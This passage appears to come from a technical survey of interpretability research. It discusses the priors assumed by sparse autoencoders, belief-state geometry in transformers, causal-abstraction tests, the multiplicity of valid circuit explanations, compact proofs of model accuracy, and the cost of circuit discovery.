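The second is that the strengths $f_i$ are independent and each has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Since the strengths can't be negative here, only the positive half applies, and the probability of $f_i$ is proportional to $e^{-f_i/s}$, where $s$ is the average strength. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, Bayes' rule gives

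$$-\log P(f\mid x)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big\|x-\sum_i f_i d_i\Big\|^2+\frac1s\sum_i f_i+\text{constant}$$

Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ doesn't change which strengths are most probable, and it turns the right-hand side into the autoencoder's loss, with penalty weight $\lambda=2\sigma^2/s$.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses this interpretation, which goes back to Olshausen and Field's work on sparse coding in the 1990s. It makes the choice of $\lambda$ a claim about the network. For example, $\lambda=0.2$ is right if the noise has a variance of 0.02 and the average strength is 0.2.

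The shape of the prior also matters. The Laplace prior lowers a lone feature's strength by $\lambda/2$ and removes any feature weaker than that. A Gaussian prior would penalize the squares of the strengths, which makes features smaller but almost never exactly zero.

The same prior also explains why autoencoders tend to merge features that often appear together. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for "red" and one for "round", and a picture of a tomato produces the activations $x=(1,1)$. The two true features each need a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A single "red and round" feature, pointing along the diagonal, needs a strength of only $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Both descriptions reproduce the activations exactly, but with $s=0.2$ the prior makes the merged feature about 19 times as probable.

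The problem comes from assuming that features are sparse and independent. If "red" and "round" each occurred in 1% of pictures and were independent, they would occur together in only one picture in 10,000, and a feature that merged them would seldom be useful. Superposition plays no part in the problem, because the two directions are perpendicular.

"Red and round" is a reasonable feature if later layers use only the combination, but it misdescribes the computation if some later neuron responds to "red" alone. The layer's activations look the same in both cases, though the later weights could show the difference.

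### The geometry an autoencoder expects

Using an autoencoder also means making assumptions about how concepts are arranged. For example, a layer might represent temperature along one direction, with cold at 1, warm at 2 and hot at 3. A ReLU feature is active on everything to one side of a threshold, so it can pick out cold or hot, but not warm alone.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out which assumptions different autoencoders require. It also introduces SpaDE, an autoencoder that measures how close an activation is to learned reference points, so it can have a feature for warm alone.

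| Design | Which features are active | What it expects of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Those with positive values | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold | The same |
| TopK | The $k$ largest | Concepts lie at different angles and have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Those with the nearest reference points | Concepts are far apart |

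One experiment used artificial clusters of points, some of which no straight line could separate from the others. It scored features with F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate but at most 0.5 on one that it couldn't, while SpaDE scored 1 on both.

In another case, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than its number of dimensions. A $k$ that suits the largest cluster would therefore use far too many features for the smallest.

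Hindupur and colleagues built these clusters to violate the assumptions, so the autoencoders' failure is unsurprising. They also tested the autoencoders on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and on the vision model DINOv2. On the grammar, SpaDE had a perfect feature for each part of speech, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. On photographs from ten categories, SpaDE had the best features in every category and perfect ones in a few.

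These tests are more realistic, but they also require a prior belief. They score a feature by how well it matches a part of speech or a category of photograph, which makes sense only if the network uses those concepts. SpaDE relies on concepts being far apart and can produce overly narrow features, and Hindupur and colleagues don't present it as the best autoencoder for every purpose.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws a related distinction between methods that treat concepts as directions and methods that treat them as points. The network that adds modulo 113 represents each number as a point on a circle. A direction-based method can describe the circle with a few features that together span its plane, while a point-based method would place landmarks around the circle and describe every other point as a weighted average of nearby landmarks. Either can reproduce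 the activations accurately, but someone reading the features one at a time could easily miss the circle.

### Independence over time

An autoencoder's loss on a text is the sum of its losses on the individual tokens. Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the loss implies a prior in which the features at each token are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under this prior, the "wizard" feature at one word of a story about a wizard provides no information about the features at the next word. The prior also implies that about as many features are active at the 5th word as at the 500th.

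Neither is true of language models. Lubana and colleagues found that, in two models, the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grows steadily over the course of a text. They also found that the activations of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation.

A false prior doesn't necessarily give false results. An autoencoder can still activate "wizard" at every word of the story if the activations require it. The prior does harm when it limits the number of active features too tightly. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the activations vary in at least as many directions as the number of features the autoencoder may use at once, an accurate autoencoder has to switch between different sets of features even for nearly identical activations. A smooth path through the activations then breaks up into unrelated pieces.

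An alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts. An attention layer predicts one part from the earlier tokens, and a sparse autoencoder describes the remainder. Only the remainder has to be independent over time.

The researchers trained both kinds of method on activations from a billion tokens in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. On web text, the new method's normalised reconstruction error was 0.139, the same as the best standard autoencoder's. Reconstruction error therefore gives no reason to prefer either, and the choice depends on which prior is more believable and on other tests.

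One such test used sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Grouping the words by the similarity of their standard autoencoder features gave the misleading reading, in which "old" describes "man", while using the predictable part of the new method's features gave the correct reading. In stories, the predictable part was similar for words within the same event and changed between events. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictable part's similarity to the slowly changing part of the activations was 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for standard autoencoders.

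These results show that the new method preserves information about context that standard autoencoders lose. They are weaker evidence about how the model uses that information, since most of them compare patterns of similarity without changing the model. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder may not be independent over time either. In a late layer of a Llama model, the remainder dominated the description. They suggest that the standard prior may suit late layers better, because by then the model has discarded much of the context in favor of information about the next token.

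The same problem arises in other architectures. In a convolutional network, an autoencoder that handles each position separately treats neighbouring positions as independent, although their windows overlap. In a recurrent network, each state is computed from the previous one, so the states are not independent over time.

### Predicting the activations from the task

When researchers know exactly how the training data were generated, they can work out what an ideal predictor would need to track, then look for that in the network. This made modular addition convenient to study, and the approach also works when the data are partly random.

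A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example that repeats three steps endlessly. Step A emits 0, step B emits 1, and step C emits 0 or 1 at random. An observer sees only the digits and has to infer which step comes next. The observer's belief state is the set of probabilities they assign to the three steps.

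Let the row vector $\eta$ be the current belief state, and let $T^{(x)}$ be a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to $j$. After token $x$, the new belief state is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the three-step process, this gives

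| Digits seen so far | A | B | C | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next digit, but an ideal predictor must still distinguish them. Suppose the next digit is 0 in both cases. After 1, 0, 0, the process must be at step B, so a 1 follows. After 0, 1, 0, it must be at step A, so a 0 follows. A network trained only to predict the next digit therefore benefits from keeping information that it doesn't need until later.

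Shai and colleagues trained transformers on data from two processes of this kind and computed the correct belief state for every possible input. They then fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the belief states. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales, inside a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. Applying the linear map to the 64-dimensional residual stream reproduced this fractal.

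A linear map fitted from that many dimensions might produce a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several checks. When they fitted the map on 20% of the data, it worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point. The pattern also developed gradually during training.

The other process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The final layer alone didn't represent them well, but all the layers together did. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-bit predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. This is good evidence that the network keeps more information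 than the next prediction requires. The final layer can discard the extra distinctions because its output is used only to predict the next bit.

If someone assumed the wrong process, the map would probably fit poorly. But a poor fit could also mean that the network represents the belief states nonlinearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. The map also has the usual limits of a probe.

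### How attention changes the geometry

The update rule is a problem for attention. It works one token at a time, each belief depending on the previous one, whereas an attention layer handles all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single attention layer can do instead. It can start from the long-run average $\pi$ and add a separate correction for each token seen so far:

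$$r_d=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big(P(\text{current state}\mid\text{token } s\text{ alone})-\pi\big)$$

In Mess3, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ at every step. A token's correction is therefore multiplied at each step by $1-3x$, an eigenvalue of the state transition matrix. With $x=0.15$ the factor is 0.55, so tokens one, two and three steps back count 55%, 30% and 17% as much as the current one.

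The researchers trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 and found that attention fell with distance at this rate, almost regardless of which tokens were present. The theory also predicted the directions the attention head added to the residual stream. Right after attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the correct one, as the formula implies, and the MLP then warped it into nearly the right shape.

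When $x$ is above 1/3, the factor becomes negative and the theory's prediction is more surprising. If $x=0.5$, for example, the process always leaves its current state, so evidence that it is in a state now is evidence against its being there at the next step. The corrections should therefore alternate in sign. Attention percentages can't be negative, so a single head should fail, while two heads that add opposite vectors should succeed. Piotrowski and colleagues found this when they trained transformers with one head and with two.

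This goes further than the linear map because it explains why the attention pattern has its shape and how many heads the task needs. At the first two positions, however, the token vectors pointed the opposite way from the prediction. Each hidden state in Mess3 has its own characteristic token, and the theory matched the activations closely when the process emitted that token between 20% and 60% of the time, but the match gradually weakened outside this range. Piotrowski and colleagues also did not fully work out how the MLP performs its part of the computation.

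### Recurrent networks and ordinary text

The argument for belief states is stronger for recurrent networks than for transformers. A recurrent network's state is its only record of the past, so if the network predicts as well as possible, the state must contain everything useful for predicting the future. A transformer can look back at earlier positions, so the same conclusion is only a hypothesis there. Shai and colleagues cite a 2024 hackathon project that found the same geometry in recurrent networks trained on their processes, and they expect to find it in Mamba.

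The prediction is less definite for an actor-critic agent that sees only part of its surroundings. The agent learns to earn rewards rather than to predict everything it will see, so it could ignore any distinction that doesn't affect its rewards.

The theory is much harder to test on natural language. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas a language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Nobody knows the process that generates ordinary text, and computing the correct beliefs for a process that large would be infeasible. The process would also have more hidden states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a model would have to compress its beliefs, and the theory doesn't yet predict which information it would keep.

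Board games offer a possible intermediate step. In Othello, the board position determines which moves can follow, so it corresponds to the belief state. Other researchers had already found representations of the board in a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves.

Another option is to give an ordinary language model data from a known process. Lubana and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the words visited on a 500-step random walk around a graph whose points were labelled with everyday words such as "apple" and "car". The model began to predict neighbouring words on the graph, and its activations had a layout similar to the graph's. The researchers then replaced the last word's representation with that of another point, using the predictable part extracted by their own method. For four of the nine points, the model's predictions changed to the substituted point's neighbours. The model had to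 infer the graph's connections, but each word names the current point, so this experiment doesn't test whether the model tracks a hidden state.

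## How can an explanation be tested, and is it the only one?

When Lubana and colleagues put another word's representation into Gemma and checked whether the predictions changed to match, they were testing a claim about one variable. Causal abstraction applies the same kind of test to a whole algorithm. It starts with a mapping $\tau$ that translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables. For every change $i$ to the network $N$, within some chosen set, there must be a matching change $\omega(i)$ to the algorithm $A$, and the two must have the same effect:

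$$\tau(\text{result of }N\text{ after }i)=\text{result of }A\text{ after }\omega(i)$$

If this holds, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

### Testing a network that adds

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces the method with a network that adds three whole numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One hypothesis is that the network computes $S=x+y$ at one internal location, keeps $z$ at another, and then adds $S$ and $z$.

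Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* tests this with the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 4, 5, 6. In the algorithm, $S$ is the sum of the first two numbers, so it is 4 for the first input and 9 for the second. Replacing the 4 with the 9 changes the algorithm's answer for the first input from 9 to 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then runs the network on 1, 3, 5, but copies in the activations that 4, 5, 6 produced at the location thought to hold $S$. If the network outputs 14, it matches the algorithm. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with an exact prediction of the output.

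If the location held $y+z$ instead, the swap would give 1 + 11 = 12, and if it held $x+z$, the swap would give 10 + 3 = 13. Some inputs can't distinguish these hypotheses. The 2021 paper's illustration uses 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6, for which all three hypotheses predict 12. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's, called interchange intervention accuracy.

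A network may also spread $S$ over several neurons. Suppose two neurons hold

$$p=0.6S+0.8z,\qquad q=0.8S-0.6z$$

and the output is $1.4p+0.2q$, which always equals $S+z$. Copying $p$ alone from the second run gives 14.32, and copying $q$ alone gives 9.68, so neither neuron is $S$. But $S$ equals $0.6p+0.8q$, and replacing only the part of the state along that direction gives exactly 14. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search, which learns such directions by gradient descent.

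Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the swap test to two networks that predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined "every", "some" and "not" in tricky ways, and a tree-shaped logical algorithm gave the correct labels. BERT, a transformer, was right on 88.5% of test cases and partly matched the algorithm internally. An LSTM, a recurrent network, was right on 46.3% and didn't match it at all. A network that fails a task is unlikely to contain the algorithm for it, so this comparison doesn't show that the method suits transformers better than recurrent networks.

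*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that ablation, activation patching, steering and sparse autoencoders all fit into this framework, so the framework's weaknesses matter for much of the research on circuits and features.

### Thousands of explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation of a network can pass such tests. They trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A person could build XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as

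$$(A\text{ or }B)\text{ and not }(A\text{ and }B)$$
$$(A\text{ and not }B)\text{ or }(B\text{ and not }A)$$

The researchers started from the network and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 536 each, in which every neuron stands for a logic gate. They then started from only two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they describe different steps or put the same steps in different parts of the network.

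As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity. A larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

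Some of these alternatives could arise because a network computes the same thing in more than one way. Suppose a network computes XOR in both of the ways above and outputs the average. Removing either half lowers the output for "true" from 1 to 1/2. With a cut-off of 1/4, this still counts as true, so each half passes as a perfect circuit, even though an explanation that mentions only one half is wrong about the network. A stricter test would also check whether the omitted parts affect the output. Méloux and colleagues recommend tests like this. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, since it didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

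They also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for some purposes, but the two accounts of XOR would lead people to expect different results from editing a neuron, even though they agree on all four inputs.

These were plain networks doing toy tasks, and nobody has counted explanations this way for a large transformer. Still, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can find different circuits for the same language model behaviour, depending on how they do the analysis.

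### When the mapping does the computing

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. If the mapping can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as texts do.
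- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some set of activations that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second assumption means that each layer's activations still contain all the information in the input. In the network that adds, an unrestricted mapping could compute $x+z$ itself from a layer that only stores the three numbers separately, making it look as if the layer had computed the sum. The third assumption ensures that, after any swap, some state of the layer produces the answer the algorithm predicts, and the mapping can then select that state.

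The theorem shows that such a mapping exists but not that anyone could find it, so the researchers tried to learn mappings from trained networks with three layers of 16 neurons. In their first task, a network receives four items and must determine whether the first pair matches, whether the second pair matches, and whether those two results are the same. Linear mappings worked for the intermediate results in the earlier layers but did much worse in the third. With a non-linear mapping, a ten-layer network, agreement was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex mappings reached over 80% agreement even on networks with random weights.

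Sutter and colleagues then used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on a version of the indirect-object task. The algorithm's one variable recorded which of the two names was repeated. After training, only the two larger models could do the task. Yet non-linear mappings matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover untrained models, because they violate its last assumption. Most likely, the mapping itself learned the task.

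A mapping can also fail. For an algorithm that copies the first of the four items, agreement stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping, which the researchers attribute to mapping networks that were too small. A mapping fitted on one set of names also did badly when tested on another, so testing on inputs unlike those used to fit the mapping is a useful safeguard.

### The price of a simpler mapping

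One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. A rotation can't compare two items or identify which name was repeated, so if a rotation reveals a variable, the network probably did most of the computation. In the largest Pythia model, agreement under linear mappings roughly followed the model's accuracy during training, while agreement under an eight-layer mapping was almost perfect throughout. Linear mappings are not fully reliable either, since agreement under them was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy.

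Allowing only linear mappings assumes something about how the network stores information, and the assumption can be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position as a size along that direction. Suppose the first position has size 1 and the second 0.1. A symbol in both positions then has size 1.1 along a single direction, and no rotation can separate the two occurrences. A researcher who allowed only linear mappings would miss the variables for which symbol is in each position.

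Researchers disagree about whether large language models store causal variables non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in a pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that neural networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and they see no principled rule for how complex a mapping may be.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some mapping can match to it, because the mapping gives real control over the network. But they think such a match explains little unless it helps predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, if a model checks whether a price lies between two numbers, a good explanation should still work when the price is in Turkish lira instead of dollars. They expect the right restriction on mappings to vary with the kind of network and the task. Testing explanations on new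 inputs is sensible, but researchers can only test the inputs they think to try.

### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can also check a method on a network whose circuit they already know. Tracr was built to produce such networks by compiling programs into transformer weights. *Tracr* (2023) compares ordinary interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar object. But the paper predicts that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way.

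Interchange intervention training, introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), builds a known algorithm into a network during training. The network learns to give the right answers with and without swaps. For example, the network that adds would have to return 9 for 1, 3, 5, and 14 when the activations for 4 + 5 replace those for 1 + 3 at a chosen location. *InterpBench* (2024) uses a stricter version that also trains the parts outside the circuit to have no effect. This rules out the kind of redundancy in the averaged XOR network.

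InterpBench contains 85 transformers trained to implement circuits from Tracr programs, and one trained to implement a simplified version of GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. The indirect-object model has six layers with four heads each and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. All 86 networks are more realistic than compiled ones because gradient descent set their weights. But people designed their circuits, so a method that finds them might still miss the less orderly circuits that networks learn in ordinary training.

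Nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary language model's behaviour, so benchmarks compare methods by their effects. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) uses four tasks and five models. One part tests how well methods find circuits, by scoring how faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. The best methods estimated each component's effect or learned which components to switch off. The other part tests how well methods find a particular variable, such as one in a proposed algorithm. Distributed alignment search, which learns from labelled examples, did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

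*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark. It reports gains from combining several circuit-finding methods and from discarding components whose effects were unstable. Methods with non-linear parts were substantially better at finding variables, but Sutter and colleagues' results make this improvement hard to interpret, because a more flexible method may score higher by doing some of the computation itself.

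Tracr, InterpBench and MIB use only transformers, so a method that does well on them could fail on other architectures. Recurrent networks trained on a known automaton are a partial substitute, because they show whether a method recovers the right rule but not whether it finds the right internal states. The hand-written curve detectors for InceptionV1 have an exactly known circuit, but it covers only a small part of a convolutional network. A comparable test for actor-critic agents would need a known circuit for both the actor and the critic.

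### Measuring an explanation by a proof

Anyone can prove how accurate a network is on a finite set of inputs by running it on all of them. Such a proof is exact but long. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reasoned that someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as much with far less calculation. They use an explanation to design a procedure $C$ that takes the network's weights and returns a number, and they prove that for any weights

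$$C(\text{weights})\le\text{true accuracy}$$

A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee or lengthen the proof, but it can't make the guarantee false, because the inequality holds for any weights. The length of the proof and the tightness of the guarantee therefore together measure the quality of the explanation.

They tested this on 151 small transformers that return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention head, no MLP and a residual stream of 32 dimensions, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller, so for 7, 3, 20, 5 nearly all the attention goes to the 20. Sequences like 19, 19, 20, 19 are harder, because the 20 gets only about 53%.

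There are about 17 million possible sequences, but the second proof in the table checks only those with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For 7, 3, 20, 5, it checks combinations of 20 and 5 with 7, and of 20 and 5 with 3. This proof uses the finding that the order of the numbers hardly matters. The third proof also uses the account of how the head attends and copies.

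| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check at most three different numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how the head attends and copies | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof works well. It needs about four million times less computation, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is much less impressive. Gross and colleagues found that its guarantee depends heavily on how it handles the small leftover terms in the weights that the explanation doesn't cover. Without one refinement, the guarantee fell to 34.9% for about the same amount of computation.

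A proof must assume that these leftovers combine in the worst possible way, which can be many times worse than their typical effect. ARC's mechanistic estimates avoid this assumption by giving up the proof's guarantee.

Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one could in principle build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. If $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the largest possible error after layer $\ell$, then

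$$\varepsilon_\ell\le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1}+\text{new error in layer }\ell$$

where $K_\ell$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer can double a difference and adds 0.01 of its own, the bound after ten layers is about 10. The paper traces part of the new error to features that act on the same MLP neuron, so superposition has a measurable cost here.

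Researchers have extended compact proofs to a few other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that combine two rearrangements of four or five objects into one. Its explanation gave tighter guarantees with shorter proofs than earlier explanations of the same networks. Comparing proofs in this way is a clearer way to choose between competing explanations than comparing diagrams. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues had described what the MLP's outputs looked like but not how its ReLU neurons produced them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains this as numerical integration, in which a sum over many neurons approximates an integral, and supports the account with a formal proof.

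*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade causal explanations from any other method. Contrived mappings should also score worse, because checking a complicated mapping takes many steps. But two incompatible explanations could still lead to equally short and tight proofs, so a good score doesn't show that an explanation is the only one.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

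Méloux and colleagues could list nearly every circuit only because their networks were tiny. A network with $n$ connections has $2^n$ subsets of connections, any of which might be a circuit. GPT-2 small, with about 32,000 connections between heads and MLPs, has roughly $10^{9{,}600}$ subsets. Méloux and colleagues cite Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham on the computational complexity of circuit discovery, and suggest that such results may point to fundamental limits on what interpretability research can establish.

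Even checking one proposed circuit can be difficult. A ReLU network can represent any logical formula built from "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a network represents a long formula, and the circuit proposed to explain it always outputs "false". The circuit is right on every input only if no input makes the formula true. Deciding whether one does is the satisfiability problem, for which computer scientists expect no method that is always fast. Researchers avoid this difficulty by testing circuits on a sample of inputs, but a circuit that passes may still be wrong on other inputs.

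Practical methods also search for a good circuit rather than the smallest one. ACDC, for example, removes connections one at a time, which takes a manageable number of tests, but the result can depend on the order. In the network that averages two versions of XOR, if the method removes one half first, the other half becomes the circuit.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes CircuitLasso, which estimates the connections from recorded activations instead of intervening on the model. The computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of locations in the model. It can need more or less computation than a leading intervention-based method, depending on how many locations the researcher wants to include.
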